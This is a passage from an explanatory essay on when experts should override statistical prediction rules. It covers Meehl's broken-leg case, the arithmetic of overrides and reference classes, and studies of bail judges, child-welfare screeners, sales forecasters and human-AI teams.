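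Arithmetic shows why the exact weights matter so little. Suppose two people make predictions from two unrelated cues, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One gives Y twice the weight of X, and the other does the reverse. Their predictions, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, still correlate .80. If the cues themselves correlate .5, as test scores and grades might, the predictions correlate .93.

Equal weights can even predict new cases better than weights calculated from data. Dawes says an analyst needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before calculated weights do better. The Illinois data had ten cues and 90 students, or only nine per cue.

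Weights sometimes matter. In Goldberg's data, calculated weights had a validity of .46 and equal weights only .34. Dawes notes that the arithmetic above works as long as the cues are not negatively correlated once they are all scored in the same direction. MMPI scores may well violate this condition, because a very distressed patient can score high on many scales at once, including scales that point to opposite diagnoses. In such cases, an analyst with enough data should calculate the weights.

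### Feedback and the conditions for good intuition

Experts could learn better weights if they regularly found out which of their forecasts were wrong. Dawes and colleagues doubt that many psychologists look up their clients years later to check a prognosis. Those who do may not have written the prognosis down, and people who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it.

A forecast can also change the outcome. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and then get a poor tip, which seems to confirm the forecast. An admissions officer who picks out a promising student may take the student's later success as proof of good judgment, even if the program caused much of it.

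In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions under pressure. They agreed that the situation must be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and that the person must have had a real opportunity to learn those regularities.

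Chess meets both conditions. After a decade of serious play, masters recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and they often see a strong move almost at once. Nurses in newborn intensive care units are a less obvious example. Some could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests were positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through cases with them and identified the cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The tests also gave the nurses fairly quick feedback on their suspicions.

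A forecaster's confidence is a poor sign that these conditions hold. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

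These conditions explain how people can acquire skilled intuition, but they don't show that intuition will beat a rule that uses the same cues. The study of the nurses didn't compare their judgments with a formula's, and researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues rather than by measuring their forecasts. The subjects in the ellipse experiment in the table had almost ideal conditions for learning. The size, shape and shade of each ellipse completely determined its value, and the experimenters gave the right answer after every trial. The subjects learned the task well, with an average validity of .84, but models of their judgments reached .89 and equal weights reached .97.

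Feedback on outcomes may also be the wrong kind. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people's judgments improved most when someone told them how the cues were related to the outcome. A person who knows this doesn't have to work out the weights from successes and failures, although applying the weights consistently is still difficult.

### Fast-and-frugal heuristics

Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues have defended human judgment differently. They argue that people use fast-and-frugal heuristics, simple rules of thumb that ignore most of the available information, and that these rules work well. In *From Meehl to Fast and Frugal Heuristics (and Back)*, Katsikopoulos, Pachur and colleagues (2008) ask how this argument fits with Meehl's findings.

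The best-known heuristic is called take-the-best. To decide which of two German cities is larger, a person checks one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first cue on which the cities differ. Suppose the first cue is whether the city has a university and the second is whether it has a major soccer team. Nuremberg and Leipzig both have universities, so the person checks soccer next. In Katsikopoulos and colleagues' example, only Nuremberg has a team, so the person picks Nuremberg without checking any other cues.

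In computer simulations published in 1999, take-the-best was sometimes more accurate than weighted sums, including sums with equal weights. One condition that favors it is that each cue outweighs all the later ones together, in which case a weighted sum can't be more accurate. For example, if three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1 and two cities differ on the first cue, the other two can contribute at most 3 points and can't reverse the decision. Take-the-best then gives the same answer as the full weighted sum.

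At first this seems to contradict Meehl, since a rule that people can use in their heads beat the kind of formula that had beaten clinicians. Katsikopoulos and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not use such heuristics. Without good feedback, clinicians can't learn which cues are most reliable, and because they have to justify their decisions, they may feel obliged to consider everything. The online notebook *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) considers another possibility, that clinicians do as well as a human brain can with limited time and information, but notes that this would not explain why they match statistical methods in some areas.

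A person who strictly follows take-the-best is predicting mechanically. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a rule can be even simpler than a weighted sum. They are much weaker evidence for the informal judgment that Meehl studied, because a computer applied the heuristic perfectly.

### Does the scoring decide the result?

Recht argues that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" because of how researchers score predictions. His argument is easiest to follow with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

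Put all the people with identical data into one group, and suppose that everyone in the group must get the same forecast, p. If a share q of them violate parole, the group's average score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last part, q(1 − q), does not depend on the forecast. The first part is never negative and is zero only when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's violation rate. If 25 of 100 parolees violate, a forecast of 25 percent for each man scores 0.1875, and a forecast of 40 percent scores 0.21. The same reasoning applies to every group, so the best set of forecasts is a table of outcome rates.

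Inconsistency also worsens the score. If a judge gives half of these men a 5 percent risk and the other half 45 percent, for no good reason, the forecasts average the correct 25 percent, but each is off by 20 points. These errors add 0.04 to the score, raising it to 0.2275.

Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the idea that once people agree on a measure of success, that measure determines the best procedure. He argues that if they agree to score forecasts by averages, we should expect a method built on averages to win.

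The derivation shows only that nobody can beat the true outcome rates when everyone has the same data. Studies were still needed because it doesn't show that experts must fall short of those rates or that a real rule must come close to them. An analyst has to estimate the rates from earlier cases, and there are seldom enough. Burgess had 3,000 parolees, but his 21 yes-or-no factors can combine in more than two million ways, so most combinations would have had no past cases. He instead counted the favorable factors, which treats men with very different histories as equivalent. Only data could show that such a crude shortcut would work. Equal weights and Wittman's judgment-based scale for electroshock patients resemble a table of outcome rates even less, and both beat the experts.

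The derivation also requires that everyone with the same recorded data get the same forecast, which rules out any benefit from extra information. Suppose an interviewer can divide the 100 parolees into 50 whose violation rate is 40 percent and 50 whose rate is 10 percent. Forecasting those rates gives an average score of 0.165, better than 0.1875, the best possible score without the interviewer's knowledge. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the clinicians had extra information, so the scoring method allowed them to beat the rules. They seldom did, and that is a finding about people rather than a consequence of the scoring.

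### What survives a change of population

Recht's derivation also requires that new cases resemble the old ones, a condition that matters outside these studies. If the new cases differ, a rule keeps only some of its advantages.

A formula gives the same answer for the same data even in a new prison or a new decade, while a tired interviewer is erratic in any setting. Rough weights also keep predicting well unless a cue's relationship to the outcome reverses. The formula's consistency then becomes a drawback, because it repeats the same mistake in every case.

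Known outcome rates are much more fragile. Suppose a parole board learned from past cases that 25 percent of a certain group violate parole, and it now uses that figure as its forecast in a prison where the true rate for the same kind of men is 50 percent. Its average Brier score rises to 0.3125, which is worse than the 0.25 that someone who knew nothing would get by forecasting 50 percent for everybody. Yet the formula behind the forecasts may still rank the men in the new prison as well as it ranked the old ones. Validity would not reveal the problem because it is a correlation, and adding the same amount to every forecast leaves a correlation unchanged.

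Recht considers this the most worrying weakness of statistical prediction. He writes that technology companies constantly retrain their systems because predictions become outdated, but medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

Dawes and colleagues reply that analysts can update a rule as results come in, and probably more systematically than experts update their intuitions. They cite Donald Rubin's 1980 study of 82 law schools over three years. Rubin predicted students' performance from test scores and college grades, moving each school's weights partway toward the average for all the schools. On new data, these weights generally did better than the school's own weights from the previous year or the overall average.

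But updating a formula requires outcomes from the new population, and a law school has to wait a year for its first grades. Until the first outcomes arrive, a parole board in a new prison could still use an old formula to judge which of two men is less likely to violate parole. To estimate how likely either man is to do so, the board would need some other basis, such as an understanding of why the violation rate might have changed.

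## When should a rare fact, such as a broken leg, override the rule?

If false alarms and missed harms are equally bad, a rare fact should override a yes-or-no rule when it makes the rule's forecast probably wrong. If missing a harm is much worse than a false alarm, a smaller doubt about the forecast can justify a precaution. But experts often think a fact is decisive when it is not.

### Meehl's moviegoer

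Meehl introduced the broken-leg case in his 1954 book. As Recht retells it, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower the probability to almost zero. Meehl returned to it in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, in which a sociologist has an equation that predicts who will go to the movies.

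The sociologist left broken legs out of the equation because none of the 750 people in the sample had one, which made it impossible to calculate a weight. If one person in 1,000 has a broken leg at any given time, a sample of that size has a 47 percent chance of including nobody with one, and one or two cases would be too few to measure the effect. A much larger sample would solve the problem for broken legs but not for all the other rare things that keep people at home.

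To handle broken legs, the sociologist can add a line to the procedure by hand: if the person can't walk, predict that they will stay home. The procedure is still mechanical, although the new line does not come from the sample. But this only works for exceptions that somebody has thought of in advance.

Meehl gave four features of the case that make the override safe:

- The broken leg is an objective fact, which anyone who takes the trouble can check.
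- Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect, because almost nobody with a freshly broken leg goes out to the movies.
- There are no interactions, meaning that the effect does not depend on the person's other characteristics. A broken leg keeps a young chemist at home as surely as an old historian.
- The forecast does not depend on a doubtful theory. Psychologists who disagree about everything else agree about broken legs.

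He contrasted the professor with a patient whose psychologist might want to override the rule's forecast because the patient supposedly has a problem with "mother-figures." This case has none of the four features. A second psychologist might not find the problem. People who have such a problem don't all behave alike, and its effect may depend on the patient's age or family. Predicting behavior from it also relies on a theory of personality that many psychologists reject.

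In Grove and Meehl's version, the professor is in a hip cast. They emphasize that he almost certainly has the injury and that it will almost certainly keep him at home. If each is 99 percent certain, the chance that he stays home is about 98 percent.

Weaker links give a very different result. Suppose a rule gives a patient an 80 percent chance of staying in treatment, but the psychologist believes he has a mother-figure problem and will quit. Suppose also that such diagnoses are right 70 percent of the time, and that 60 percent of patients with the problem quit, compared with 20 percent of the others. The patient's chance of quitting is then 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48 percent. The diagnosis more than doubles the risk, but a forecast that he will quit is still slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

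### The arithmetic of overrides

Grove and Meehl agree that it would be absurd to follow the equation in the professor's case, but they use simple arithmetic to argue that the example doesn't justify overrides in general. When an expert and a rule make the same forecast, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the outcome is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases, so the expert beats the rule overall only by being right in more than half of them.

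Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. The table compares an expert who often overrides it with one who rarely does.

| Overrides | Expert right | Rule would have been right | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 800 |
| 150 | 60 | 90 | 770 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 816 |

The expert who made 150 overrides had good reason to doubt the rule, which would have been right in only 60 percent of those cases, compared with its usual 80 percent. Reversing it was still a mistake, because the rule would have been right more often than wrong.

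The expert could express this doubt more accurately with probability forecasts. Suppose the rule gives its predicted outcome a probability of 80 percent in each of the 150 cases. Since that outcome happens in 60 percent of them, the rule's average Brier score is 0.28 (lower is better). Reversing the forecast to 20 percent would worsen the score to 0.40, while reducing the forecast to 60 percent would improve the score to 0.24. Many facts too weak to justify an override are still a good reason to be less confident.

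Grove and Meehl also work backward from experts' overall accuracy to the accuracy of their overrides. If experts' overrides were usually right, experts would predict better than rules overall. The comparative studies show that they don't, so Grove and Meehl conclude that overrides based on supposed broken legs tend to be wrong.

This conclusion is a little too strong. In the studies where the two methods tied, the experts must have been right in roughly half of the disagreements. The argument also depends on counting every disagreement as an override, even when the expert never saw the rule's forecast. It is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if experts knew the forecast and changed it only for a special reason.

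Experts may overestimate how often they are right to override the rule, partly because they remember their successes more easily. Grove and Meehl quote the economist William Stanley Jevons, who wrote in 1874 that "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss." The expert in the second row of the table can recall 60 cases in which following the rule would have been a mistake, but the 90 cases in which the rule would have been right are easier to forget.

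### Good overrides among careless disagreements

Grove and Meehl concede that these totals may hide good overrides. But in many disagreements with the rule, perhaps most, the expert has noticed nothing special and has badly or inconsistently weighed the same facts the rule uses.

The 150 disagreements in the table could be such a mixture. Suppose the expert had found a special fact in 20 of them and was right in 18, while the other 130 were careless and the expert was right in only 42. The expert is still right in 60 of the 150, and the total is still 770. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that the expert's overrides did harm, although the 20 based on a special fact did a lot of good.

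Bad advice could make this expert worse. If a supervisor persuaded the expert to ignore special facts but did nothing about the careless disagreements, the total would fall from 770 to 754. If the expert instead followed the rule except in the 20 special cases, the total would rise to 816.

Grove and Meehl suggest that, if research confirms this pattern, experts should learn to accept that the rule is generally better and override it only for very clear reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study on the question, though other researchers have measured the results of overrides.

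They also argue that facts can matter even when they are rare. A wrong forecast matters to the patient it concerns, however unusual the case, and many different rare facts can together be common. If there are 200 such facts, each affects one person in 1,000, and they occur independently, about 18 percent of people have at least one. A rule that ignores them all could be wrong about many people, even though each fact alone hardly affects its accuracy.

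An expert who looks for something unusual about a person will often find it. Most unusual facts don't change the forecast much, and the expert has to pick out the few that do. Interviews are a chance to discover such facts, but Bishop and Trout report in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* that admissions officers, employers and parole boards tended to predict less accurately from a file and an unstructured interview than from the file alone. Some of those interviews may have revealed a fact as important as a broken leg, but on average the misleading impressions seem to have outweighed the useful discoveries.

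### When one mistake is worse than the other

So far, each wrong forecast has counted equally. In practice, failing to prevent a serious harm is often much worse than taking an unnecessary precaution, and this changes how sure an expert needs to be before overriding the rule.

Suppose a rule predicts that a hospital patient will not fall during the night. A nurse notices that the patient is dizzy from a new medicine and considers asking someone to sit with him. Let p be the chance that he will fall if nobody sits with him. Count an unnecessary precaution as a loss of 1 and a fall that nobody tried to prevent as a loss of k, and assume that the precaution always works.

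If the nurse takes the precaution, it turns out to be unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p. If the nurse does nothing, the expected cost is p × k. The precaution is worthwhile when

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1)

When the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, as in the earlier arithmetic. If a fall is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, the threshold drops to 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

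An expert can therefore make the forecasts less accurate and still do good. Suppose that all 150 overrides in the table were warnings of a harm that the rule did not predict. The expert was right in 60 cases and wrong in 90, so the number of correct forecasts fell from 800 to 770. But if a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the warnings prevented harm equivalent to 540 false alarms and caused only 90. The overrides would be worthwhile as long as a missed harm was more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

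The threshold is higher if the precaution is unreliable. If having someone sit with the patient prevents only half of the falls, the nurse needs to think the chance of a fall is above 18 percent, rather than 10, to justify it. An expert also needs to be more certain to cancel a precaution than to add one. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, an expert who wants to skip a precaution the rule recommends should be more than 90 percent sure that the patient is safe.

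If one kind of error does more harm than the other, that is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an expert's judgment is better than a rule. If the rule produces probabilities, the hospital can use the same 10 percent threshold and assign someone to every patient whose risk is above it. The nurse improves on this only by knowing something that moves a patient across the threshold. For example, the rule might put this patient's risk at 4 percent because it doesn't include the new medicine, while the nurse correctly puts it at 15 percent.

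Very low thresholds are hard to use well because people are poor at telling one small probability from another. Suppose a missed harm is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary precaution, and an expert orders precautions in 1,000 cases, believing that the risk in each is 2 percent. If the risk is 2 percent, 980 of the precautions are unnecessary, but the other 20 prevent harms as bad as 1,980 unnecessary precautions. If the risk is actually half a percent, 995 are unnecessary, and the other 5 prevent harms only as bad as 495 unnecessary precautions. The expert would need to follow a great many cases to find out which risk is correct.

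Someone also has to choose k. In a parole decision, a false alarm can mean keeping a man in prison who would have obeyed his parole conditions. How many such men it is acceptable to hold to prevent one crime is a moral question that no one can answer from psychiatric training or a table of violation rates.

### Do frequencies apply to a unique person?

All of this assumes that how often an outcome occurs in a group is relevant to predicting it for one member. Allport denied this, arguing that each person's outcome is certain one way or the other. If he was right, the rule would give no sound forecast for an expert to override.

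Grove and Meehl reply with a story about a prisoner whom a mad dictator forces to play Russian roulette. Two revolvers are on the table, one with five live rounds and one empty chamber, the other with one live round and five empty chambers. If the prisoner survives, he goes free.

The prisoner will pull the trigger only once. Whichever revolver he picks, the chamber that comes up will either contain a round or not, so in Allport's sense his death is either certain or impossible. But the odds still matter for that single pull. Anyone who wanted to live would choose the revolver with one round, because it gives a five in six chance of survival instead of one in six.

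Grove and Meehl's other example is a patient considering a risky operation who asks how many people die from it. The doctor replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be "a mere statistic." Few patients would accept this answer. They think the appeal to uniqueness is persuasive because of an assumption nobody would openly defend, that an expert who studies the individual will know exactly what will happen. Allport himself wrote that perfect prediction would require knowing all the causes in a case. An expert who doesn't know them all is also giving a probability, even if only a vague one such as "usually."

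The frequencies can come from the person's own past behavior. The table for Professor Glotz, for example, records how often he went to the movies on past Fridays.

Recht writes that for the people affected by a decision, the effect on the individual matters more than the effect on the average, and that doctors and judges often consider benefits that an actuarial score leaves out. This is a good reason not to let a forecast settle every decision, but it doesn't justify ignoring the forecast, since the prisoner uses the odds entirely for his own benefit.

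The Russian roulette example is convincing because everyone agrees on how to count the chambers. With real people, it is often unclear which cases to count.

### Choosing the reference class

Grove and Meehl illustrate the problem with Meehl's own chance of dying within a year. He was a white man of 75, and insurers had a huge amount of data on men like that. But he had a damaged heart valve, which raised the risk. He was not overweight, walked five miles a day and had given up smoking, all of which lowered it. He had some thickening of the heart muscle, which raised it again. Each description puts him in a different reference class, and the classes can have different death rates that are all correct.

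The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1938 that a forecaster should use the narrowest class that contains enough cases for a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree. If the true death rate is 5 percent, a sample of 10,000 men will usually come within about 0.4 percentage points of it, and a sample of 100 within about 4 points. Reichenbach's advice does not settle whether 100 men who closely resemble Meehl are better evidence than 10,000 who resemble him less. Statisticians can combine the two figures instead of choosing one, much as Rubin did for the law schools.

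Sometimes no single class is the narrowest. Grove and Meehl imagine one study that finds an 80 percent success rate among depressed patients with three symptoms. A second study records only one of those symptoms but separates patients by age or by the number of earlier episodes. A patient may belong to a group in each study, and neither group contains the other.

An insurance company's doctor examines the applicant and makes a recommendation, but according to Grove and Meehl, the company follows a strong actuarial finding if the two disagree. This makes sense for a company that sells thousands of policies and can absorb a mistake about any one of them, but it is less attractive when a single mistake could be a disaster.

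The broken-leg case shows another weakness in Reichenbach's advice. The relevant narrow class is professors with broken legs, but the sociologist's sample contains none. A sociologist who looked for a class with enough cases would return to professors in general, and again predict that this one will probably go to the movies.

The correct forecast comes from a class that is broader in most respects: people who can't walk, whatever their profession and wherever they want to go. Grove and Meehl point out that common knowledge about immobilizing injuries isn't specific to movies. Experience with thousands of injured people therefore supports a forecast about an event that nobody in the sample experienced. But recognizing that this is the right class requires understanding what a broken leg does.

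### Probabilities that don't come from frequencies

Meehl accepted that a rational probability need not come from a frequency. He pointed to the first atomic bomb, for which there were no earlier cases to count. Grove and Meehl give a more ordinary example. If someone repeatedly scores 75 on IQ tests, and other evidence also shows that they are intellectually disabled, we can be almost certain that they will not earn a doctorate in theoretical physics, even without data on the academic careers of similar people.

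An expert can therefore reasonably depart from a table without another table to replace it. But Meehl did not think others should simply trust an expert who does so. In a passage that Recht quotes from the 1954 book, Meehl allows that a clinician may notice unusual patterns that statistical techniques miss. He adds that once these patterns lead the clinician to a definite guess, researchers can check it like any other forecast. If a clinician says that a case is different, or that "this time I'm surer," researchers should find out how often the clinician has been right when saying such things before.

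This makes it possible to test overrides even when each one depends on a fact that never recurs. One professor breaks a leg, another is snowed in and a third is called for jury duty, but an expert who overrides the rule in all three cases is building a record. The record doesn't need to be very long if the expert is very good. Someone no better than a coin toss would get at least 18 of 20 overrides right only about once in 5,000 tries. A short record with a few mistakes is much weaker evidence, because the same person would get at least 3 of 4 right nearly a third of the time.

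Such a record has its own reference-class problem, because someone must decide which earlier overrides resemble the present one. If a psychologist was right in 18 of 20 overrides, all concerning physical injuries, that is good evidence about the next broken leg but very weak evidence about a patient who supposedly has a problem with mother-figures.

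## How often are experts right when they override a rule?

Experts who are free to override a rule are usually less accurate than the rule alone. In a study of bail judges in an American city, about 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Overrides tend to be more accurate when the expert has reliable information that the rule doesn't use, or can see that the rule's data are wrong.

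Grove and Meehl called for research on broken-leg overrides in 1996, but few researchers since then have separated these overrides from ordinary disagreements with a rule. Most have measured all of an expert's departures from the rule together, though they have studied experts who had seen the rule's forecast.

### Experts who saw the rule's answer

After comparing judges with a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis, Goldberg gave experts the formula. According to Dawes and colleagues, the experts' judgments were still less valid than the formula's.

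In 1984 Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to use patients' test results to detect intellectual decline caused by brain damage. A statistical rule was right in 83 percent of new cases. Inexperienced clinicians were right 63 percent of the time without the rule's conclusions and 68 percent with them. For experienced clinicians, the figures were 58 and 75 percent. The rule helped both groups, but they would have done better by copying it. In every 100 cases, the experienced clinicians' overrides added eight more errors than they removed.

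Expertise can make people worse at using a rule. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people picked which candidate had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award in past seasons. The researchers told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew little about baseball did better than people who knew a lot, apparently because they relied on the rule more often. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following the rule.

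These experiments are weak evidence about broken-leg cases. In the two diagnostic studies, the clinicians had only the data that the rule used, so they had no additional facts to find. Dawes and colleagues also point out that researchers had tested overrides in only a few settings.

### How to score a bail judge

After an arrest, a bail judge decides whether the defendant can go free until trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the decisions of 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and it recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. The judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations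 to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release.

It is hard to tell whether these overrides were good. A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one, even if both are equally good at spotting risky defendants, because the lenient judge also releases higher-risk defendants. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

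But some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The researchers dealt with this by using the way cases are assigned. Each case goes to whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work similar shifts see similar defendants on average. If one judge released everyone with a score below some cutoff, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate for the whole group. The rate should be about the same for the low-scoring defendants who came before any other judge.

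Judges rarely released everyone, but many came close. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew the best-fitting line and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. This gave estimated misconduct rates of 14.7 percent for all defendants and 13.8 percent for the just over 80 percent whom the algorithm would have released. A judge who released about the same share and had a misconduct rate of 17 percent would be about three points worse than the algorithm.

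After allowing for chance variation in each judge's results, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges had more misconduct among the defendants they released than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. The average excess was 2.4 percentage points. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release.

The comparison with random choice is less certain. Of the defendants who went free, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, more than the 14.7 percent expected if everyone had gone free. Since 83 percent of defendants were released, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the rest would have committed misconduct if released, making them lower-risk, on average, than the defendants who went free. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of one point, and an error of that size would change the 9 percent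 by about six points.

The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more robust. When the researchers extended the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse. The share was still 91 percent when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, in case judges cared more about violent crime than about missed court dates.

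### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues' estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to single out the top 10 percent, so they compared a more loosely defined high-skill group with the rest. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Some of these judges may therefore have been no better than the algorithm, but as a group their misconduct rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's. The low-skill judges' rate was 3.5 points higher than the algorithm's.

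The high-skill judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the other judges and had no more experience. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other background characteristic clearly mattered. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

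The researchers modeled each group's release decisions from the facts the algorithm used, much as Goldberg had modeled his judges, and found that both groups used those facts in nearly the same way. The low-skill judges did worse than the models of their own decisions, which is the usual result, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs. The high-skill judges' departures from their usual weights must therefore have reflected something valid about the defendants.

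Much of the judges' extra information was in a written report, which they normally used to reach a decision before a hearing of less than five minutes. The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the others to release defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, although that charge did predict misconduct. In a survey, the low-skill judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the high-skill judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

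Dramatic events also affected the low-skill judges more. After a low-skill judge heard a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the judge's release rate for other defendants fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

Part of the high-skill judges' success may have come from preventing misconduct through the conditions they set, rather than from predicting it. They were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial.

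The study shows that a minority of experts can override well even when the group as a whole does poorly. It doesn't show how often judges were right when they acted on a special fact, because it covers every kind of disagreement. Research in other fields, which Angelova and colleagues summarize, is also mixed. Managers who often overrode a hiring test made worse hires, and most of doctors' departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know when the guidelines don't fit.

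### Overrides that helped

Some of the best evidence for overrides comes from a software fault. Screeners at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from its records. The fault turned some of the algorithm's input data into zeros, so the displayed score was sometimes wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones.

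When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, the screeners investigated almost 60 percent of the calls whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. The algorithm marked the riskiest calls for mandatory investigation, which a screener could refuse only with a supervisor's approval. Screeners investigated 66 percent of the marked calls, but only 57 percent of those marked by mistake.

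They could do this because they had heard the calls and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

The screeners may not have predicted better than a working algorithm would have. The study mainly compared their decisions with the algorithm's own corrected score, and agreement with that score shows only that they noticed the fault's effects. Social workers' visits to the families provided a more independent check. The social workers opened a case for more than half of the visited families whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, and for 15 percent of the other visited families in that range. This suggests that the screeners had found families with a real need, although nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners turned away.

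Sales forecasting offers far more cases. Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and their planners then adjust the forecasts to allow for events such as promotions. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate.

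Fildes and Goodwin (2007) suggest in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* that making a large adjustment takes courage, because senior managers will notice if it goes wrong. Planners therefore tend to make large adjustments only when they have reliable news about a coming event. Many of the small adjustments seemed to be tinkering. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early than of those they see later, when they are tired.

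The direction of the adjustment mattered too. Outside the fourth company, a retailer, more than a third of upward adjustments should have been downward, probably because the planners shared the sales department's optimism. Together, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Making only the downward ones would have reduced it by more than 20 points.

To score an override fairly, one has to know what the expert was trying to predict. The retailer's planners raised the average error from 32 to 65 percent when they adjusted forecasts upward, but they were often estimating how much stock would keep the shops from running out, which should be higher than the most likely level of sales.

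The planners may also have done well partly because some of the companies' statistical forecasts were poor. These used only the last six months of data, too little to show a seasonal pattern. An adjustment can improve a forecast like that without being better than a good formula. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, a newer paper by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, analyzed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of products.

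### Do experts know something the rule doesn't?

An expert can be less accurate than a rule overall and still know something useful that the rule misses. Rohan Alur and colleagues devised a test for such knowledge in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023). The test pairs cases that the algorithm cannot distinguish and checks whether the expert can tell them apart.

Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients with identical recorded data. In each pair, a doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two needed hospital care. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the data, the admitted patient would be the one who needed care in about 50 pairs. If it happened in 65 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would get 65 or more of the 100 pairs right less than once in 500 times.

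Alur and colleagues applied their test to emergency doctors treating patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients reflected valuable information that a standard risk score did not capture, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. Replacing the doctors with the score would therefore have lost some information, but letting them overrule it freely could have made the decisions worse. The test doesn't show how to use the doctors' information without also accepting their errors.

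A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations did relatively well at creating content such as text or images.

Combining people with AI also worked better when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. People who are good at a task are probably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes. The experiments appeared between 2020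 and 2023, so they used much weaker AI systems than today's.

In the successful overrides, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, people had information that the rule lacked. The screeners could look up the correct record, the people identifying birds could see the bird, and the sales planners who made large changes often knew of a particular event. Unsuccessful overrides more often came from reweighing facts the rule already used, or from vivid but not very informative facts, such as another defendant's crime.

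### Bishop and Trout's case against overriding

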